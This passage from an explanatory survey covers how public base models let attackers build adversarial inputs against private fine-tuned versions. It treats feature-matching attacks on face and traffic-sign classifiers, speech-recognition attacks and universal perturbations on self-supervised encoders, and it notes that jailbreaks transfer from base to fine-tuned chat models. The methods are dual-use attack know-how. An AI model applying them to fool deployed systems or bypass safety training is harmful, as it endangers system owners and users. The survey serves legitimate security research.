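# Public base models as a means of attacking their private fine-tuned versions

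## A public base model, a private fine-tuned version, and why attacks carry over

Most organisations that use a neural network do not train it from scratch. Training usually has two stages. In *pretraining*, a developer with a great deal of computing power adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, on a broad collection of text, images or sound. In *fine-tuning*, another organisation continues training the network on a smaller collection that suits one job, such as transcribing Polish or answering a bank's customers. A *base model* is a pretrained model whose weights the developer has released for anyone to download and run. A *derivative* is a fine-tuned version of a base model that its maker keeps private.

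The owner of a fine-tuned model may keep its weights private, but most of what they contain comes from a base model that anyone can download. This creates a security problem because an attacker can look for inputs that defeat the base model and try them on the fine-tuned version. How often this works depends on what the owner changed and how much the attacker can learn about the fine-tuned version.

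### What the owner changes, and why the owner hides it

The *delta* is everything that separates a derivative from its base, and it can have up to three parts. The first is changes to the base model's own weights, which the owner makes through further training.

The second is a new head. In most networks, an *encoder* turns the input into *features*, the vector of numbers computed at an inner layer, and a *head*, the final layer or layers, turns the features into an answer. The head of a network pretrained to name a thousand kinds of object has the wrong set of answers for reading traffic signs, so someone who wants to use the network for that task discards the old head and trains a new one. The owner may leave some or all of the encoder's layers unchanged; these are called *frozen layers*.

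The third part is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the owner trains while the base weights stay fixed. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. In a layer whose base weight matrix is $W_0$, the derivative computes with

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $r$ (the rank) is their narrow dimension and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many.

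Training a large language model from scratch is prohibitively expensive (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *One Leak Away*), so firms tend to build their products on the same few public base models. Each firm's own money and data go into the delta between the base and its fine-tuned version. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) note that the base can circulate openly, while the adapter embodies task data, training investment and proprietary capability.

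On the owner's servers, hiding the delta mostly means not publishing it. On a phone or a camera, hiding it is harder because the user holds the hardware and can readily inspect its memory, as *LoREnc* (2026) points out. Designers therefore turn to a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the operating system cannot read. These environments are slow or have little memory. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of up to fifty times for running a whole model inside one. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) puts the secure memory of the smallest chips at tens of kilobytes, far less than even a compact model needs.

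TEESlice runs the heavy arithmetic of a public base model unprotected on an ordinary graphics processor. Only the small privately trained parts (LoRA layers, for language models) and some light operations of the base run inside secure hardware, and these make up about 3.4 percent of the arithmetic on average. Li and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows which public base the device uses.

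### Copying a model and fooling it

Keeping the delta secret might stop a rival from copying the model, or it might stop an attacker from fooling it. Most of the engineering just described is meant to prevent copying.

TEESlice keeps every privately trained weight inside secure hardware. Earlier designs fine-tuned the whole network and split it afterwards, which left some of those weights in ordinary memory. An attacker who combined the exposed weights with a public pretrained model could build a copy 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as one built from the protected model's answers alone. Having the entire model gave 4.57 times, so the earlier designs gave almost no protection. With TEESlice, the figure falls to 1.32. Li and colleagues list misbehaviour, theft and leaks of private data as harms caused by attacks on deployed models, but they study only theft and the recovery of information about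 training data.

*Amulet* (2025), a system for protecting models on users' devices, also excludes attacks that need only the model's normal outputs. It aims only to keep the attacker from learning anything beyond what those outputs reveal. Li, Ma and Yan, too, leave the extraction of a model through its legitimate answers out of scope. An attacker who wants to fool the model rather than copy it does not need the delta, only a good enough *surrogate*, which is a model the attacker can inspect and use in place of the target while building the attack. A split design leaves one in ordinary memory. The cases that follow all concern protection against fooling.

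### How gradients find an adversarial example

An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration is the *perturbation*, and the largest one the attacker allows is the *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$. For images, the budget usually applies to each pixel. A budget of 8/255 means no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. For sound, *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) required a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 decibels, so the speech has at least about 500 times the power of the added noise.

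To find such an input, the attacker runs training backwards. During training, a developer measures the model's error on an example with a *loss* function, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) with respect to the weights, and moves the weights the other way. The attacker leaves the weights alone, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and moves the input so that the loss goes up. In the one-step version that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe,

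$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $x'$ the adversarial example. Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. No single change matters much. But a modest colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and the small rises in loss add up.

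Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and clipping the result whenever it leaves the budget. The formula above gives an *untargeted* attack, which counts any wrong answer as a success. A *targeted* attack aims for one chosen answer, so the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one.

Another variant targets the model's features instead of its answers. The attacker picks an inner layer and perturbs one image until its features at that layer resemble those of a very different image. This matters for fine-tuned models because an attacker who does not have the new head cannot compute its loss, but can still change the features it receives and so cause it to give a wrong answer.

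For chat models, the corresponding attack is the *jailbreak*, an input that makes a safety-trained model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Words can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can, so the attacker searches over different wordings, or over an accompanying image if the model accepts one. An attacker who has the weights can still use gradients to guide the search.

### Why shared weights should help the attacker

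An attack *transfers* when someone builds it on one model and it also works on another. This happens even between models with no known family connection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images built on several public CLIP models (networks that learn to match pictures with captions) also manipulated closed commercial systems, and that a screenshot of such an image was enough to mislead a reverse image search. The paper's explanation is that the perturbations act on concepts that any model with a similar view of images would pick up. Wiyatno and colleagues mention a related idea, that models trained on the same data may learn the same statistical regularities and so be fooled by the same inputs. They also call the underlying cause of adversarial examples an open question, so both explanations are tentative.

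A base model and its derivative have more in common than similar training data, since one started out as the other. Nafez and colleagues turn this into a short argument. Let $\mathcal{L}_t$ be the loss of the private derivative. The attacker cannot see it, and so spends the budget in the direction $u_b(x)$ that raises the base model's loss fastest. For a small budget, the derivative's loss then rises by approximately

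$$\epsilon\,\big\langle \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t(x,y),\; u_b(x)\big\rangle .$$

If the budget limits the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the perturbation, this equals $\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t\rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with direct access to the fine-tuned model would get $\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t\rVert$, so the cosine is the share of a direct attack's effect that carries over. When fine-tuning begins, if the task and the head are the same, the two models are identical and the share is 1. Fine-tuning then moves the gradients apart. Two random directions in 150,000 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, which would leave a share near zero. Separately trained models have a larger share than that, for the reasons above, but a fine-tuned model starts with a higher share still.

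The argument holds only for small perturbations and does not predict how fast the angle grows, so that has to be measured. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public speech-recognition models, two of them from OpenAI's Whisper family, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the fine-tuned versions with audio altered using only the public originals. The attack raised the average word error rate over the twelve combinations of model and language from 16.4 to 92.6 percent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript, so it can pass 100 percent if the model inserts enough words. The same attack on the base models gave about 136 percent (an average over the reported figures), so fine-tuning weakened it somewhat. With Polish recordings and two of the models, increasing the training speech from 30 hours to 1,000 lowered the error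 rate under attack by only four or five points, to about 82 percent, while ordinary transcription kept improving. This test used one language and a single pass over the data, and the task did not change, which is about as favourable to the attacker as fine-tuning gets.

Attackers should have an even greater advantage when the private model keeps the public encoder frozen. A perturbation then shifts the features identically in the attacker's copy and the private model, and only the head is unknown. A 2018 attack on "student" networks through their public "teachers" exploits this. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) attacks models that classify electrical recordings of the brain, and compares those that put a new head on a frozen public encoder with those whose owners fine-tuned the whole model. At the smallest of three budgets, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) under attack was 34.7 percent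 for the frozen-encoder models and 54.9 percent for the fully fine-tuned ones. At the largest, the figures were 21.6 and 42.7 percent. Full fine-tuning weakened the attack at every budget but never eliminated it.

### What the attacker can see of the derivative

The attacker always has the full base model, so the cases differ in the attacker's assumed access to the fine-tuned model. With *white-box* access, the attacker sees the fine-tuned model's weights and gradients. Keeping the delta secret is meant to prevent this. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like any customer or the owner of a device that runs the private part in secure hardware. With *no-box* access, the attacker has no contact with the fine-tuned model while building the attack, and the finished input has to work the first time.

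Authors use these terms loosely. Nafez and colleagues call the deployed model a black box, but their attacker never queries it, so their attack is no-box as the term is used here. Tan and colleagues define the no-box attacker more fully, as someone who knows which base model the owner started from and has its weights, but doesn't know the private training data or the training procedure. The attacker may also fine-tune the base model on unrelated data to get a range of models to practice on.

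Assuming that the attacker knows which base model was used is sometimes a large assumption. An attacker with black-box access may be able to check a candidate with a *provenance test*, a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. An attacker with no access has to identify the base from another source, such as the firm's own announcement.

### How to read a transfer figure

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed on the model tested, by whatever rule the study adopts. For image classifiers the rule is simple, because the label is either wrong or it is not. For jailbreaks someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and Tan and colleagues leave that to another language model that acts as judge. They also use a stricter measure, the *transfer success rate*,

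$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f_b(x'_i)\big)\wedge J\big(f_t(x'_i)\big),$$

in which $f_b$ is the base model, $f_t$ the derivative, and $J$ equals 1 when the judge finds the model's answer to the $i$-th of $N$ attack inputs harmful. An input counts only if it works on both models. Suppose that out of 100 inputs 60 work on the base, 45 of those also work on the derivative, and 5 more work on the derivative alone. The attack success rate on the derivative is 50 percent and the transfer success rate 45 percent, while 75 percent of the attacks that worked on the base carried over. All three numbers are correct, and an author could call any of them "transfer".

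A study's result, whichever measure it uses, means little without three comparisons. The first is with no attack. The 92.6 percent error rate in speech recognition is alarming because the same models made errors on 16.4 percent of words without interference. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to give the derivative the harmful request in plain words, since some derivatives may answer it anyway.

The second comparison is with an attack built on an unrelated model. Images built on public CLIP models can mislead commercial systems whose origins are undisclosed, so success against a derivative does not by itself show that the weakness came from the public base. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks built on a model's own base carried over significantly better than jailbreaks built on other base models. The inherited weakness is the difference between those two success rates, and it may be much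 smaller than the attack's overall success rate.

Finally, the researchers, who hold both models, attack the derivative directly to measure how much less successful the attacker is without access to the delta. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar comparison, though without fine-tuning. Attackers who could change 10 bytes of a file evaded the detector 90 percent of the time when they had the model itself, and 35 percent of the time when they had only a model of the same design, retrained from a different random start. The 90 percent rate shows that the detector was fragile and that the lower rate came from a mediocre surrogate. When the attackers trained several such surrogates and attacked them together, they came close to the direct result. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) likewise warns that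 a low transfer rate between detectors of faked images may reflect a poor match between the two models and not a robust target.

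## Face recognition and traffic signs: attacking a student network through its teacher

In 2018, developers could build an image classifier with few resources by copying a public network and retraining its last layers. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) investigated whether the public network would then help an attacker fool the private one, in what they believed was the first extensive study of the question. They call the public network the *teacher* and the private one the *student*.

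In a small test, a public face-recognition network retrained on ten photographs of each of 65 people named the right person 93.47 percent of the time. A network of the same design, trained on the same photographs from random weights, did little better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues chose how many layers to freeze by accuracy alone, as a model's owner would. For faces, freezing everything except the new layer gave 98.55 percent accuracy, while retraining every layer gave only 75.85. For traffic signs, freezing 15 of 16 layers gave 62.51 percent, freezing none gave 94.39, and freezing ten gave 96.16. The number of frozen layers also turned out to matter a great deal for security.

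The attacker in this study knows which layers the owner froze. This is often public, because cloud providers' tutorials specify which layers to freeze. The attacker has neither the student's weights nor its training images, and sends the student only the finished adversarial image.

### Matching the features of another image

Suppose the attacker wants the system to mistake a photograph of Alice for Bob. The attack needs one photograph of Bob, and it doesn't have to come from the owner's training set. The attacker runs Bob's photograph through the base model as far as some layer $K$ and records the features there. Then the attacker alters Alice's photograph in small gradient steps that bring its features at the same layer closer to Bob's, which takes about two minutes per pair of images on one graphics card. The total change has to stay within a budget $P$:

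$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert \phi_K(x') - \phi_K(x_t) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x_s) < P .$$

Here $x_s$ is Alice's photograph, $x_t$ is Bob's, $x'$ is the altered picture and $\phi_K$ is the part of the base model up to layer $K$. The formula does not depend on the derivative model.

The distance $d$ is DSSIM, a measure of visible distortion that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. It runs from 0 (identical images) to 1, so the budgets below are not comparable with the per-pixel budgets of other studies. Wang and colleagues also tried limiting the Euclidean length of the change, but at a similar success rate this left tattoo-like blotches on the faces.

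The untargeted attack repeated this procedure with target images from five different classes and kept the result whose features came closest to those of its target image.

### Why an exact match defeats every head

Write the derivative as $S(x) = h(\phi_K(x))$, where $h$ is everything above layer $K$, all of it secret. If the owner froze the first $K$ layers, $\phi_K$ is the same function in both models. So if the altered picture matches Bob's features exactly,

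$$S(x') = h(\phi_K(x')) = h(\phi_K(x_t)) = S(x_t).$$

This holds for any $h$, however many layers it has and whatever data the owner used to train it. The derivative classifies Alice's altered photograph as it would Bob's real one, so the attack fails if the derivative doesn't recognise Bob in the real photograph. The argument holds only if everything that reaches the upper layers passes through layer $K$. In networks where shortcuts skip several layers, the attacker treats the whole skipped block as one layer.

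Changes small enough to go unnoticed almost never produce an exact match, so the attack's success also depends on the head. Suppose a network has only two features at layer $K$. Bob's photograph gives $(4, 0)$, Alice's gives $(0, 4)$, and the attacker can only move Alice's picture to $(3, 1)$. The secret head multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and answers "Bob" if the sum is positive and "Alice" if it is negative.

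If the weights are $(1, -1)$, Bob's photograph scores 4, Alice's scores $-4$, and the altered picture scores $3 - 1 = 2$, so the attack works. If the weights are $(1, -3.5)$, Bob's photograph still scores 4 and Alice's scores $-14$, but the altered picture scores $3 - 3.5 = -0.5$, and the system answers "Alice". Both heads classify the two real photographs correctly, and the attacker can't tell which head the owner has.

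More generally, if $e$ is the remaining mismatch in the features and $w$ is the head's weights, the mismatch shifts the score by $w \cdot e$, which is at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert e \rVert$. The attack is certain to work when this bound is smaller than Bob's own score. The attacker can shrink $e$ but has no information about $w$, so treats every feature as equally important. When the owner has retrained several layers above $K$, the mismatch passes through all of them before it affects the answer.

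### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues built one derivative for each of four tasks, freezing however many layers gave the best accuracy. The face network started from VGG-Face, trained on 2.6 million photographs, and learned to recognise 65 people who were not in VGG-Face's training data. The other three started from networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs of everyday things. For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of images that the derivative classified correctly.

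| Task | Classes | Frozen layers | Accuracy without attack | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 65 | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 1,000 | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 102 | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

(The paper gives the traffic-sign budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another, with the same success rates.)

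Pairing faces at random made the task harder than it had to be. Many pairs had an actor as the source and an actress as the target, or differed in lighting and hair colour, whereas a real attacker could pick a source who already resembled the target. Even so, more than 90% of attempts succeeded.

The iris figures are weaker evidence. The untargeted attack on irises succeeded almost every time, whichever layer the attacker matched, because that classifier was already fragile. Randomly deleting 2 percent of the input pixels cut its accuracy from 88 to 52 percent. The targeted figure is better evidence, since noise alone would rarely make the classifier choose one particular person out of a thousand.

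Success falls as the number of frozen layers falls, but the four tasks also differ in their data, their number of classes and, for flowers, the design of the base model. A second set of tests gives a cleaner comparison. Wang and colleagues built derivatives by following tutorials from Google, Microsoft and the PyTorch project, and Microsoft's tutorial used the same 102 kinds of flower. When the researchers started from a 16-layer base and froze everything but the last layer, the targeted attack succeeded 99.4 percent of the time at a budget of 0.003, compared with 1.1 percent against the fully retrained flower network at the same budget. The base models still differed, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The frozen version was also less accurate, at 82.25 percent.

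Google's tutorial led the user to freeze every layer but the last, and its sample code offered no other option. The attack on the resulting five-class flower classifier succeeded 96.5 percent of the time with a perturbation budget of only 0.001. In these tests the researchers identified the base model from the fine-tuned model's answers to a few specially made images, rather than assuming they knew it. For ethical reasons they did not attack customers' deployed systems, and they told the three companies about their findings before publishing.

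### The wrong layer, and other failures

The attack's success depended on which frozen layer it matched. The face network had 15 frozen layers, and matching features at layer 13 or deeper kept the targeted success rate above 88.4 percent. At layer 10 and shallower, the rate fell to 1.2 percent. For irises, it similarly fell from about 96 percent to under 40 percent. An exact match at any frozen layer would in theory carry through to the last one, but shallow layers respond to lines and edges, and a picture of Alice can't acquire Bob's lines and edges without visibly becoming a picture of Bob. The mismatch is therefore larger at shallow layers, and it passes through more layers before the output.

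For traffic signs, where the owner had frozen the first ten layers, the attack succeeded most often when it targeted the tenth. Success fell at deeper layers because training had changed them, so the base model no longer predicted their features. An attacker who doesn't know how many layers were frozen can start at the deepest layer and work back towards the input, trying a few images at each. Success rises as the attacker nears the right layer, but this search requires querying the student.

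Retraining every layer was the strongest obstacle to the attack, but it isn't always an option, because an owner with little data has to stay close to the base model. When Wang and colleagues cut the face data from 90 photographs per person to 50, freezing two fewer layers dropped accuracy to 19.1 percent, while the version with only a new last layer still reached 97.69 percent.

Nor does retraining every layer guarantee distance from it. PyTorch's tutorial classifier told ants from bees. With all but the last layer frozen, the attack succeeded 88.0 percent of the time, and with every layer retrained it still succeeded 87.4 percent of the time. The researchers put this down to the tutorial's short training at a low learning rate, which barely moved the weights. With only two classes, any wrong answer is also the targeted one, so the test was an easy one. Still, the flower network and the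 insect network were both "fully fine-tuned", and one resisted the attack almost completely while the other hardly resisted it at all. How far the weights moved mattered more than how many layers the owner allowed to move. (The most effective of the defences in the same paper uses this, by retraining the derivative to push its features away from the base's.)

The method depended on matching features. When the researchers instead used a standard white-box attack to make the base model misclassify images under its own labels, fewer than 0.3 percent of those images fooled any of the four derivatives. Wang and colleagues blamed the different output layers, but the size of the changes may matter as much. Attacks of this kind typically look for the smallest change that crosses the base model's own decision boundary, so they may stop long before disturbing the features much. Even the iris classifier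 was rarely fooled, although it failed under almost any other disturbance, which suggests that the changes were tiny.

### Attacking without a picture of the target

Feature matching needs an image of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, removed that requirement. They studied a face-recognition login system, where an attacker may know nothing about who is enrolled and is content to get in as anyone.

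Their attack exploits the last layer, which usually computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features and then applies *softmax*, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and one very large feature can make those differences large. Suppose two people are enrolled, one feature has weight 0.03 for the first person and 0.01 for the second, and all other features are zero. At a feature value of 24, the scores are 0.72 and 0.24, and the system gives the first person a probability of about 62 percent. At 1,000, the scores are 30 and 10, and the probability is above 99.9999 percent. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but they are almost never exactly equal, so a large enough feature value will almost always give one person a probability near 100 percent.

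Rezaei and Liu therefore used the public VGG-Face network to make images that drive one of its 4,096 features to about 1,000 and the rest to zero or below. The images don't have to pass for ordinary photographs, so the attack has no perturbation budget and can start from a blank picture. The attack also doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model, so one set of images can be used against every system that uses the same frozen base.

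Classifiers for five people identified 87.82 percent of the crafted images as one of the five with at least 99 percent confidence. With 20 people, the share was 79.16 percent. The attacker cannot control which person the classifier names, and some people are much harder to trigger than others. It took about 48 images on average to trigger all five people at least once, and 413 to trigger all 20. Adding two more new layers to the head lowered the five-person figure only to 85.67 percent. Against a speech model pretrained on spoken digits and retrained on five command words, 98.21 percent of crafted inputs succeeded.

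These classifiers had to assign every face to a known person, so photographs of random strangers passed the 99 percent threshold 12.60 percent of the time with no attack. Rezaei and Liu repeated the test after adding a "none of these" class trained on other people's faces. Strangers' photographs then never passed, but the crafted images still did 78.24 percent of the time. ZOO, a black-box attack, succeeded about as often (81.01 percent) but needed over 800,000 queries to the derivative, compared with one for the crafted image.

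The attack works by producing feature values that no face produces, so a simple check for such values stops it. In real photographs the largest feature value averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22. Limiting the crafted images to a peak of 50, so that they would pass such a check, reduced the success rate to 0.0007 percent. Wang and colleagues' attack does not produce such values, because it aims for the features of a real face.

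### Attacking without the labels

Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, returned to small, per-pixel changes and tested how much an attacker loses without the head. They first trained classifiers separately on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and used one to attack another. Instead of using the surrogate's head, they computed the average features of each class and pushed the image's features away from its own class's average and towards the others. At a budget of 8/255 this cut the victim's accuracy to 10.57 percent, compared with 11.01 percent for an ordinary attack that used the surrogate's head. At 4/255 the ordinary attack did slightly better (35.24 against 37.64 percent). The head made little difference, although the attacker still needed labelled images to compute the averages.

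Their second attack did not need those either. The victim was a derivative with a frozen ImageNet encoder and a new last layer for the ten CIFAR classes. The attacker knew only the encoder, not what the classes were or how many there were. A public encoder usually comes with its original head, which here sorts pictures into ImageNet's thousand categories. The attacker uses that head to find the categories ranked just below the top one for the image, and pushes the image towards one of them. These categories may have nothing to do with the victim's task, but they indicate a direction in which the features change easily, and the attack worked better when it aimed for a highly ranked category than for an unlikely one.

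The victim's error rate rose from 22.10 to 66.19 percent at 8/255. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38 percent, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the encoder. The setup is also somewhat unclear, because the paper describes the victim as a ResNet50 but the encoder under attack as "the same" ResNet18.

This attack resembles the one that failed for Wang and colleagues, who also gave the derivative model images built with the base model's own labels. The later version uses the whole budget instead of stopping at the first wrong answer, which may explain much of the difference in results. The victim model's fragility probably explains some of it.

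### What later work changed

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent counterpart to the toy example with two heads. It attacked detectors of AI-generated images that put a small secret head on a frozen public encoder. Pushing an image's features away from where they started fooled detectors built on three different encoders 50, 51 and 28 percent of the time. Attacking through a substitute head, trained on the same kind of data, raised success to 100, 99 and 56 percent, compared with 100, 100 and 62 percent for an attacker who had the detector itself. An image's features can move a long way without crossing the line between real and fake, and the attacker can use the substitute head to estimate where that line is.

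So keeping the head secret gave some protection against the cruder attack, but an attacker could easily train a substitute. For the detector that used CLIP, 100 real and 100 fake images from the original training set were enough for a 98.5 percent success rate. Keeping the training data secret helped the owner more. Success fell to 85 percent when the attacker trained the substitute on different images, and to 70 percent when the attacker also didn't know how the owner had distorted the training images to make the detector more robust.

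Later evidence is mixed on the other main finding of 2018, that retraining the whole network protects it. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders. Attacks built on other classifiers from the same encoder were much less effective when the owner had retrained every weight, as Wang and colleagues would have expected. But an untargeted attack on the encoder's features alone stayed effective whether or not the owner had retrained them, and on average came close to white-box results. The 2018 results for the flower network also suggest that untargeted attacks can still work after full retraining, since the attack forced the chosen answer 1.1 percent of the time but some wrong answer 37.25 percent of the time.

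The attacks of 2019 and 2020 gave up control over the model's answer in exchange for requiring less of the attacker. Rezaei and Liu's attacker is accepted as someone, but the weights determine who, and Abdelkader and colleagues' attacker causes errors without choosing them. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) tries to restore that control for an attacker who has the public encoder but no access to the private task. It counts any wrong answer other than the intended one as a failure.

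## Self-supervised image encoders: one perturbation for many unknown tasks

The public networks that Wang and colleagues attacked in 2018 had learned from human-labelled photographs. Many later encoders learned without labels, through *self-supervised* pretraining, in which the images themselves supply the training signal. In *contrastive* pretraining, the developer makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give the two copies similar features and different photographs dissimilar ones. In *masked autoencoding*, the developer hides most of each picture and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden part. Neither method ties the encoder to a list of categories, so owners reuse the same encoder for classification, image search, object detection and other tasks.

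A self-supervised encoder usually comes without a classification head, so the attacker lacks the list of ImageNet categories that Abdelkader and colleagues used to find a promising direction. Here, too, the attacker doesn't know the fine-tuned model's task or what images it receives.

The attacks in this section mostly look for a *universal perturbation*, a single pattern that changes the model's answer when added to almost any image. The attacker computes it once, perhaps before the owner has begun fine-tuning. Formally, the attacker wants

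$$\max_{\delta}\; \Pr_{x\sim D_t}\big[F'(x+\delta)\neq F'(x)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon ,$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $F'$ the derivative, $D_t$ the images it receives and $\epsilon$ the budget per colour value. The attacker knows neither $F'$ nor $D_t$ and has to maximise something else instead.

Older universal attacks fill the gap poorly. The original method, from 2017, goes through a set of images one by one, finds the smallest extra change that pushes each across the classifier's decision boundary, and adds that change to a shared perturbation. This requires a classifier, and its decision boundary disappears when the owner replaces the head. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) trained a generator network to produce the perturbations, but again for models whose outputs the attacker could see.

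### Flooding the first layer

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the weights of three encoders before and after fine-tuning and found that the layers nearest the input changed least. The edges and textures to which those layers respond are much the same in photographs of cars and of birds. An attack on deep features aims at the part of the network that the owner is most likely to alter, so Ban and Dong attacked the first layer:

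$$\min_{\delta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p}\Big[\lVert f^{1}(x+\delta)\rVert_F^2\Big] .$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of images on which the developer pretrained the encoder, $f^1$ is the output of the first layer, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the numbers in that output. Because of the minus sign, minimising the loss makes the outputs as large as possible, without steering the features in any particular direction. The perturbation raises so many activations at once that the useful ones no longer stand out. In a network fine-tuned on cars, for example, it obscured the responses to tyres and lamps.

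Ban and Dong also tried adding the second layer's output to the objective. Their best version added a term for random noise:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert f^{1}(x+\delta)\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert f^{1}(n+\delta)\rVert_F^2\Big] .$$

Each $n$ is an image of pure noise with randomly drawn average brightness and contrast, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The noise keeps the pattern from depending on the statistics of one dataset, which matters because the derivative's images may be much darker or lower in contrast than the pretraining images.

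Ban and Dong built patterns on three main encoders: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ResNet-50) pretrained with the contrastive method SimCLRv2, and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained by masked autoencoding. For each encoder they attacked derivatives for ten tasks, including car models, pet breeds, dishes, textures, aircraft, birds and house numbers. In every case the owner had fine-tuned the encoder itself. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. The table gives average error rates over the ten tasks, which they report as attack success rates.

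| Encoder | No attack | Every pixel brightened by 0.05 | Best earlier universal attack | First-layer attack with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 12.7% | 13.0% | 59.3% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 13.6% | 13.8% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| ViT, masked autoencoding | 12.3% | 12.5% | 77.7% | 95.3% |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. With ResNet-101, the attack raised the error rate to 94.2 percent on cars but only to 14.6 percent on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 11.4 percent on house numbers. An older universal attack raised the error rate of the same CIFAR-10 derivative to 61.7 percent. With the transformer, the attack raised the error rate to at least 84 percent on every task, although the transformer's derivatives were the most accurate on average without an attack.

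The experiment makes every attack in the table look stronger than it is, because Ban and Dong ran each attack only once and reported the best result from four stages of the pattern's optimisation. An attacker without access to the derivative could not choose the best stage this way.

The same attack on a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo, another contrastive method, raised the average error rate to 59.7 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for the best earlier attack. For CLIP the figures were 93.6 and 89.1 percent, but they deserve less weight because Ban and Dong give no error rates without attack for the CLIP derivatives, and because eight of the eleven attacks produced the same error rate, 80.41 percent, on one task.

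### Why a weaker attack on the base works better on the derivative

On ImageNet, with a new linear head on the ResNet-101 encoder, the original universal attack caused an error rate of 88.1 percent and the basic first-layer attack only 37.4 percent. After fine-tuning for other tasks, the first-layer attack was stronger, at 67.0 percent against 43.9, so an attacker who chose the method that did the most damage to the base model would have chosen the weaker one. The best layers to attack also changed, from the middle layers on ImageNet to the earliest layers after fine-tuning.

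Ban and Dong attribute the reversal to how much the perturbation's direction depends on the particular images. If the first layer only multiplied the image by a matrix $W$, the gradient of $\lVert W(x+\delta)\rVert^2$ with respect to $\delta$ would be $2W^{\top}W(x+\delta)$. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ is the same for every image and stretches the directions to which the layer is most sensitive, so different images give gradients that point roughly the same way. The direction to the nearest decision boundary, however, differs from image to image. Ban and Dong measured an average cosine between gradients from different images of 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the original universal attack. A perturbation whose direction hardly depends on the pretraining images should still work on different images.

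The explanation is plausible for Ban and Dong's own method, but the measurements support it less well as a general rule. Among the seven other attacks on ResNet-101, the one with the lowest cosine (0.0008) was the most successful after fine-tuning, at 59.4 percent. The correlation they report comes mostly from the first-layer attack.

Longer fine-tuning did not protect the derivative either. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, one derivative was 55.0 percent accurate under attack after five passes through the training data. By the time training converged, after nineteen passes, its ordinary accuracy had risen by 1.6 points but its accuracy under attack had fallen to 29.0 percent. Adversarial fine-tuning, in which the owner trains on adversarial examples, helped. On ResNet-50 it kept the error rate at about 30 percent under nearly every attack, and the first-layer attack lost almost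 all its advantage. When the developer used adversarial examples only in pretraining and the owner fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the error rate under attack was still 68.9 percent.

### Adding texture without knowing the data

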